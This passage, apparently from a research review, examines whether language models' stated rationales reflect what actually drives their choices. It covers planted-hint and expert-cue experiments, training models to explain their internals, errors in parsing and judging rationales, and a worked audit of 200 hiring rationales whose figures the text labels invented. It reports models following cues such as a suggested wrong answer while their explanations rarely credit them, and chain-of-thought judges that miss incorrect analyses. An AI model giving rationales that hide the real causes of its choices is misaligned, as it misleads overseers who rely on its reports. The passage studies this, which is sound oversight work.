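2. Edit the activity at the token where the model gives its answer, either by removing the part along this direction or by replacing it with the value it would have had if the expert had named another wrong option.
3. Measure how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation move towards what they would be if the expert's sentence had really been different. No movement scores 0, and the full effect of changing the sentence scores 1.
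4. Repeat the procedure with a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which contains no information about the expert's choice.

A result passes only if the real direction has a clear effect and the scrambled direction's effect is both less than half as large and close to zero. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before looking at the final test data.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's wrong answer | Explanations that credit the expert | Largest effect of the real direction, as a share of changing the sentence | Problem |
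|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | None detected | No effect to explain |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | About 0.01% | Negligible and not specific |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.28% | Scrambled labels gave 61% to 76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less | 0.05% | Passed, but with larger edits than the controls |

The expert's choice was easy to read from the network's activity. In the first three models, the fitted directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation. But the effect on the explanation was tiny or absent, so the information was present without any sign that the network used it.

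The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the scrambled control was needed. The real direction had a bigger effect than a random direction that matched the usual pattern of activity, but the scrambled direction reproduced most of that effect with edits of about the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction passed the rule on one of two measures, but its edits were about three times as large as the scrambled direction's and twelve times as large as the random direction's, which could easily account for a larger effect.

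Two other methods had similar problems. In one, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 when the copied activity came from a run with the original expert sentence, and by 0.189 when the run had a different one. Almost any copied activity would apparently have had this effect, whatever the expert had said. The other method was a search for a few network components that carried the cue's influence on the explanation, but the signal was too weak to meet the required standard.

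Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", and this caution is right. The main test edited a single position and left the expert's sentence in the input, so the model could still have drawn on that sentence directly when it wrote the explanation. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because changing the expert's answer while keeping the model's answer fixed also changes whether the two agree.

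The difference between the two accounts matters little to someone reading a stored rationale, because the rationale leaves out the cause either way. It matters more to someone trying to improve rationales. If the explanation already draws on the cause, training might only need to get the model to name it. If it doesn't, training would have to teach the model to look for the cause.

### Training models to describe their own workings

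This kind of training requires correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes them from three procedures that researchers already use to study networks.

The first procedure describes features, which are directions in the network's activity that respond to a particular kind of text. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues used an existing collection of such descriptions. The second procedure replaces a piece of internal activity with activity from another input and records how the output changes. For example, activity from "Rome is the capital of" might change the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" from France to Italy. The third procedure removes part of the input and records whether the answer changes and to what. In this case, the part removed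 is a hint, such as "Hint: B" at the end of a multiple-choice question.

Li and colleagues then trained models to state these results without carrying out the procedure. They compared a copy of the model under study with other models that had received the same training. Another language model scored the feature descriptions for similarity, out of 100. The other two rows give the percentage of explanations that were exactly correct.

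| What the explanation had to describe | Model under study | Copy of the same model | Other trained models | Same model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | Llama-3-8B: 77.0; Llama-3.1-70B: 74.1; Qwen3-8B: 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing internal activity | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | Llama-3.1-8B: 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | Llama-3.1-8B: 58.1% | 8.9% |

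Training made a large difference. Before it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. This fits the low disclosure rates in the planted-hint experiments and suggests that asking a model without this training about such influences reveals very little.

The copies also usually did better than models from other families. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. The first row complicates this comparison between a model and others. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the model under study, described that model's features as well as the copy did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse. Similar internal activity therefore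 seems to matter more than being the same model.

The hint results have another possible explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, so it doesn't need to inspect the computation that used the hint. The advantage of models' own explanations in the prediction tests may have a similar source.

This is also not quite self-explanation, because Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy to describe it. They acknowledge this and argue that explaining the original model is more useful. In practice, an auditor would have to record which version of the model made each choice and keep an explainer for that version.

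The hint task comes closest to an everyday choice. An auditor could remove sentences from thousands of hiring requests, record which removals changed the model's pick, and train a copy of the model to predict whether removing a given sentence, such as the line about the regional director, would change the pick. But the auditor can test any particular case directly by deleting the line and running the request again. The trained copy would mainly save time when there were too many cases or sentences to test.

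Training a model to answer "What was the main reason?" is much harder, because no existing procedure takes a hiring decision and returns its main reason in a sentence. A choice between two applicants could involve many features and a long trace, whereas Li and colleagues studied single features, short factual completions and answers to multiple-choice questions. They advise checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high. For the feature and replacement tasks, the explainer's input included the internal activity, which companies don't release for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

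## Measurement errors and a worked check of stored rationales

An auditor who can't see a model's internal activity has to work with its choices and stated reasons. Mistakes in collecting or reading these can make a rationale seem to match a choice when it doesn't, or make a good rationale look false.

### Asking for the reason first

Asking a model for its reason before its choice can change the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer a survey on affordable housing as if they were American residents. The questions covered support for developments an eighth of a mile and two miles from home. Each model answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often the choices given with explanations matched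 the corresponding choices given alone, out of 360 comparisons per cell.

| Model | Choice first | Reason first | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 |

The last column is a better guide than the middle one to the effect of writing the reason first. When the choice comes first, the explanation hasn't been written yet and can't affect it. Phi-4's choices in that order still differed from its direct choices about a fifth of the time, either because the prompt mentioned an explanation or because each run was a separate random draw. A second set of direct choices would have separated these two causes.

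Averages can hide such changes. When the reason came first, 15.3% of Phi-4's answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so its average support hardly moved. Putting the reason first also changed what the reasons said, with Qwen mentioning distance 32 percentage points more often and Phi-4 34 points more often.

If a researcher collected Gemma's choices with the direct prompt and its reasons with the reason-first prompt, more than a third of the reasons would have been given with a different choice from the one recorded. Those reasons would look unfaithful even if each fitted the choice the model made with it. A researcher who used only the reason-first prompt could make the opposite mistake, finding that reasons and choices matched well although the model chooses differently in everyday use. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the two formats as separate measurements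 and don't use the reasons from one to explain the choices in the other.

Asking for a reason may affect reasoning models less. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles while giving no explanation, a one-sentence reason or a mathematical justification. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of conversational models much more than those of reasoning models, probably because a reasoning model has already worked through the gamble in its trace. Asking for a brief reason also tended to move choices closer to the highest expected payoff, so it may improve a decision. The stated reason then applies to the improved decision rather than the one the model would have made without being asked for a reason.

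### Reading the wrong answer

In the experiment on rejected options, Rastogi used a program to identify the option the model chose in each reply. In 17.1% of the replies where an independent rule could determine the choice, the program's first version returned an option the model had just rejected. In the film example, the model's reply to the irrelevant edit began with its original choice, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and then explained why it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*. The program recorded *The Hole in the Wall*, so the model appeared to have switched to the film Rastogi had edited, even though it had kept its original choice.

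Errors like this don't cancel out, because the option a model mentions while explaining itself is often the one under test. With the faulty program, six of the twelve comparisons, instead of four, would have remained significant after the correction for multiple tests. After the repair, the program agreed with the independent rule on all 10,038 replies that Rastogi compared.

Rastogi found eight defects. The program that read the choices recognised only four option letters, although one version of the experiment had six. Another rule detected complaints about parentage by searching for "son", which also matched "person" and "Johnson". The rule wrongly labelled 112 of 127 cases.

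Explanations can also cause errors when a program extracts ratings from replies. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used a program that took the last number in a reply as the model's rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so in 25 of 2,400 trials the program recorded a number from the explanation, such as an endpoint of the scale. Fourteen of these wrong numbers were within the permitted range, so a range check couldn't have caught them. The 25 errors made up only about 1% of the trials, but they affected one model and could have been mistaken for a difference in its behaviour.

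An auditor can avoid most of this by having the model put only the chosen applicant's name in a separate field. It is still worth reading a sample of replies by hand, including some where the record shows no change.

### Judges that disagree

The method used to judge whether an explanation gives a particular reason can also affect the result more than the choice of model does. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied two methods to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. One method searched for telltale words and sent any trace without them to a panel of three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every trace. The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

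| Traces | Word search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| With a hint based on someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| With a hint in the grading information | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| From Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| From OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Switching from one method to the other moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among twelve models and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. Young also reports a rate of 74.4% for the word search alone, but the paper's figures for each type of hint imply about 82%, so it is better not to rely on the 74.4% figure.

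The gap between the two methods was widest for hints based on opinions, at 43.4 points. Among those traces, 883 passed the word search and panel but failed with Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. A typical trace mentions that a professor suggested B, then contains an analysis of the chemistry and a statement that it also leads to B. The word search counts the professor as acknowledged, but Sonnet may classify the chemistry as the stated reason and the professor as a passing mention.

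Young describes this gap as a difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. But *Lie to Me* reports that the panel and Sonnet were given the same instruction, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The panel saw only traces that the word search had missed, so the gap probably comes mostly from traces that the search had accepted.

Young recommends reporting the range of results from several judges. This is sensible for comparing studies, but the two ends of the range measure different things. A mention of the professor's opinion is enough if an auditor wants to know whether a reader would learn that the professor had given one, but the stricter standard is needed to test whether the rationale presents that opinion as a reason for the choice. The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results and check the judge against a sample labelled by people,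 which Young's study lacked.

Giving a judge more information may not help. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models assess analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, they marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under stricter instructions, they accepted almost none of the analyses as correct. Depending on the prompt, a judge like this could find matches that don't exist or miss real ones.

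### Whether faithfulness tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further in their July 2026 position paper and argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. They argue that language models break all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
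| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | One model can give different answers and explanations for the same input |
| A model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | Changes in spacing or punctuation can alter the answer |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training |

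A model may still label a text as positive or negative after a researcher removes every word that expresses a feeling. Edits can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, as it did in the housing survey.

These are strong objections to a test that makes one edit and runs it once. They are much weaker against a test that measures the noise and compares the edit with it. To deal with randomness, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) used ten runs of each prompt and kept only prompts for which at least 70% of the valid runs gave the same answer. It then measured how far that answer's share fell when part of the prompt was missing:

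$$\text{effect} = \frac{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{edited}}}{c_{\text{original}}}$$

If a model picks Okafor in 90% of runs with the original applications and in 30% after the line about forklift licences is removed, the effect is $(0.9 - 0.3)/0.9$, or about 0.67. Negative results count as zero.

Because a model's answers can change with wording alone, tests that edit a question need a neutral edit as a control. In *Compared to What?* (2026), changing a patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrases, the first figure would have looked like evidence of bias. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses smaller neutral edits for the same purpose, such as replacing "said" with "stated". Some results are less sensitive to wording. When Mayne and colleagues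 tried three versions of the instructions for one model on three datasets, the normalized gain from its explanations stayed between 26% and 30%.

The objection about knowledge from training seems to me to confuse an awkward result with a bad test.

If a model gives the same answer without the words its explanation cited, it didn't need those words. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, though the auditor still has to rule out a second reason that was enough by itself to produce the answer.

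As Eftekharizadeh points out, a model could pass every behavioural test while its explanation never drew on the cause of its choice. Better controls can't remove this limit, so behavioural tests can't support conclusions about the underlying computation, though they can still support conclusions about what the choice depends on.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions. On this view, a rationale is an argument for a person to assess, and a recruiter could find a good argument for Okafor useful regardless of what swayed the model. But they also hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so someone still has to test for faithfulness. Their paper offers guidelines rather than an experiment. An auditor deciding what to do with a database of rationales is better off with a test that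 has a known amount of noise than with no test.

### A check of 200 stored rationales

Suppose a company has stored 200 hiring choices, each between two applicants and each with a one-sentence rationale. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The auditor first checks the records, which should show for each rationale which model and version made the choice, which wrote the reason, whether reasoning was on, and exactly what the second request contained. Here, the same model wrote all 200 reasons in separate calls with reasoning off, and those calls included only the applications and the choice. The rationales therefore can't provide any information about a particular trace beyond what the applications and the choice already reveal. The auditor can still test whether the rationales name what the choices depend on.

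Next, the auditor measures the noise by rerunning each original request nine times, without edits and with the original settings. In 8 cases, most of the reruns differ from the stored choice, so the auditor excludes them. The auditor also excludes 12 cases whose rationales, such as "a better overall fit", name nothing to edit. This leaves 180 cases. The auditor has to report both exclusions, because the rationales may be worst in these cases.

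The majority choice over nine runs is much steadier than the choice in a single run. If a model picks Okafor over Lindqvist 70% of the time, a single run will pick Lindqvist 30% of the time, but a majority of nine runs will pick Lindqvist only about 10% of the time.

The auditor then writes two edits for each case before seeing any results. If the rationale is that Okafor has more experience leading a team, one edit gives Lindqvist the same number of years as a team leader. The control edit changes how many years Lindqvist has belonged to a chess club, so both edits change one number in the same application. The auditor runs each version nine times and counts the decision as changed if at least five runs pick the other applicant. *ICE* (2026) recommends using several kinds of edit along with random baselines, so a fuller check would add a version that deletes the named fact.

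| | Control edit changes the choice | Control edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-factor edit changes the choice | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Named-factor edit doesn't | 12 | 129 | 141 |
| Total | 21 | 159 | 180 |

In 138 cases, the two edits had the same result, so the comparison depends on the other 42. The named-factor edit alone changed the choice in 30 of them and the control alone in 12, which gives a matched-pairs odds ratio of $30/12 = 2.5$. Across all cases, the named-factor edit changed 39 choices and the control changed 21, so the named-factor edit was 1.9 times as likely to change a choice, not 2.5 times. The difference is 10 percentage points.

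McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 30 to 12 could easily be chance. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of the 42 cases would be like a coin toss. Score a case +1 if only the named-factor edit changed the choice and −1 if only the control did. The total is 18. By chance alone it would average zero, with a variance of 42 and so a standard deviation of about 6.5. Squaring the total and dividing by the variance gives the statistic, here without the correction that some versions apply for small samples:

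$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 12)^2}{30 + 12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7$$

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5% of the time. An exact calculation from the coin tosses gives 0.8% instead of 0.5%. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 4.9.

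A few measurement errors could also undo this result. If a faulty program had invented just 7 of the 30 changes, the true split would be 23 to 12 and the statistic would fall to 3.5, below the usual threshold. Rastogi's first program had a far higher error rate than 7 in 180 cases. The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If many of them involve the same vacancy or the same applicants, treating the 42 cases as independent overstates the evidence.

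Finally, the auditor tests the rationales on 150 new pairs of applications, each similar to a different stored case. As in the simulatability tests, a language model acts as observer. It predicts 105 of the new choices correctly without the rationales and 114 with them. Adding the rationales makes 17 wrong predictions right and 8 right predictions wrong, so McNemar's statistic is $(17 - 8)^2/25$, or about 3.2. The gain of 6 percentage points is encouraging but could be due to chance.

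The gain also depends on which new cases the auditor chooses. Hong and Roth found that an explanation helped their volunteers most when the new question matched a criterion stated in the explanation. If the auditor's new cases varied only the factors named in the rationales, the gain would overstate how useful the rationales are in general.

### Wording the result would justify

Li and colleagues, who ran the test with security flaws, propose that researchers list every link between their evidence and their claim, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim with an unsupported link isn't justified, and one with an assumed link is justified only if the assumption holds. Applying this method to the auditor's possible conclusions would give the following results.

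| Wording | Justified? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "In 180 testable cases, changing the factor named in the rationale changed the model's choice more often than a control edit did." | Yes | The paired comparison tested this |
| "The named factors influenced some of the original choices." | Conditionally | It assumes that the model behaved in the original runs as it did in the reruns |
| "The rationales help predict the model's choices." | Not yet | The gain on new cases could be chance |
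| "About 22% of the rationales are faithful." | No | Some of the 39 changes may be noise, and an unchanged choice may have had a second sufficient reason |
| "The model picked Okafor because of team leadership." | No | An average over 180 cases doesn't establish the main reason in one of them |
| "The rationales report the model's reasoning." | No | The calls that wrote them never saw the traces |
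| "Age and gender played no part." | No | The auditor didn't edit either |

The company could store a short note beside each rationale: "A separate call wrote this reason after the choice, without access to the model's reasoning. In tests, changing the factors named in such reasons affected choices more often than a control edit did. These tests do not show why the model made this particular choice."
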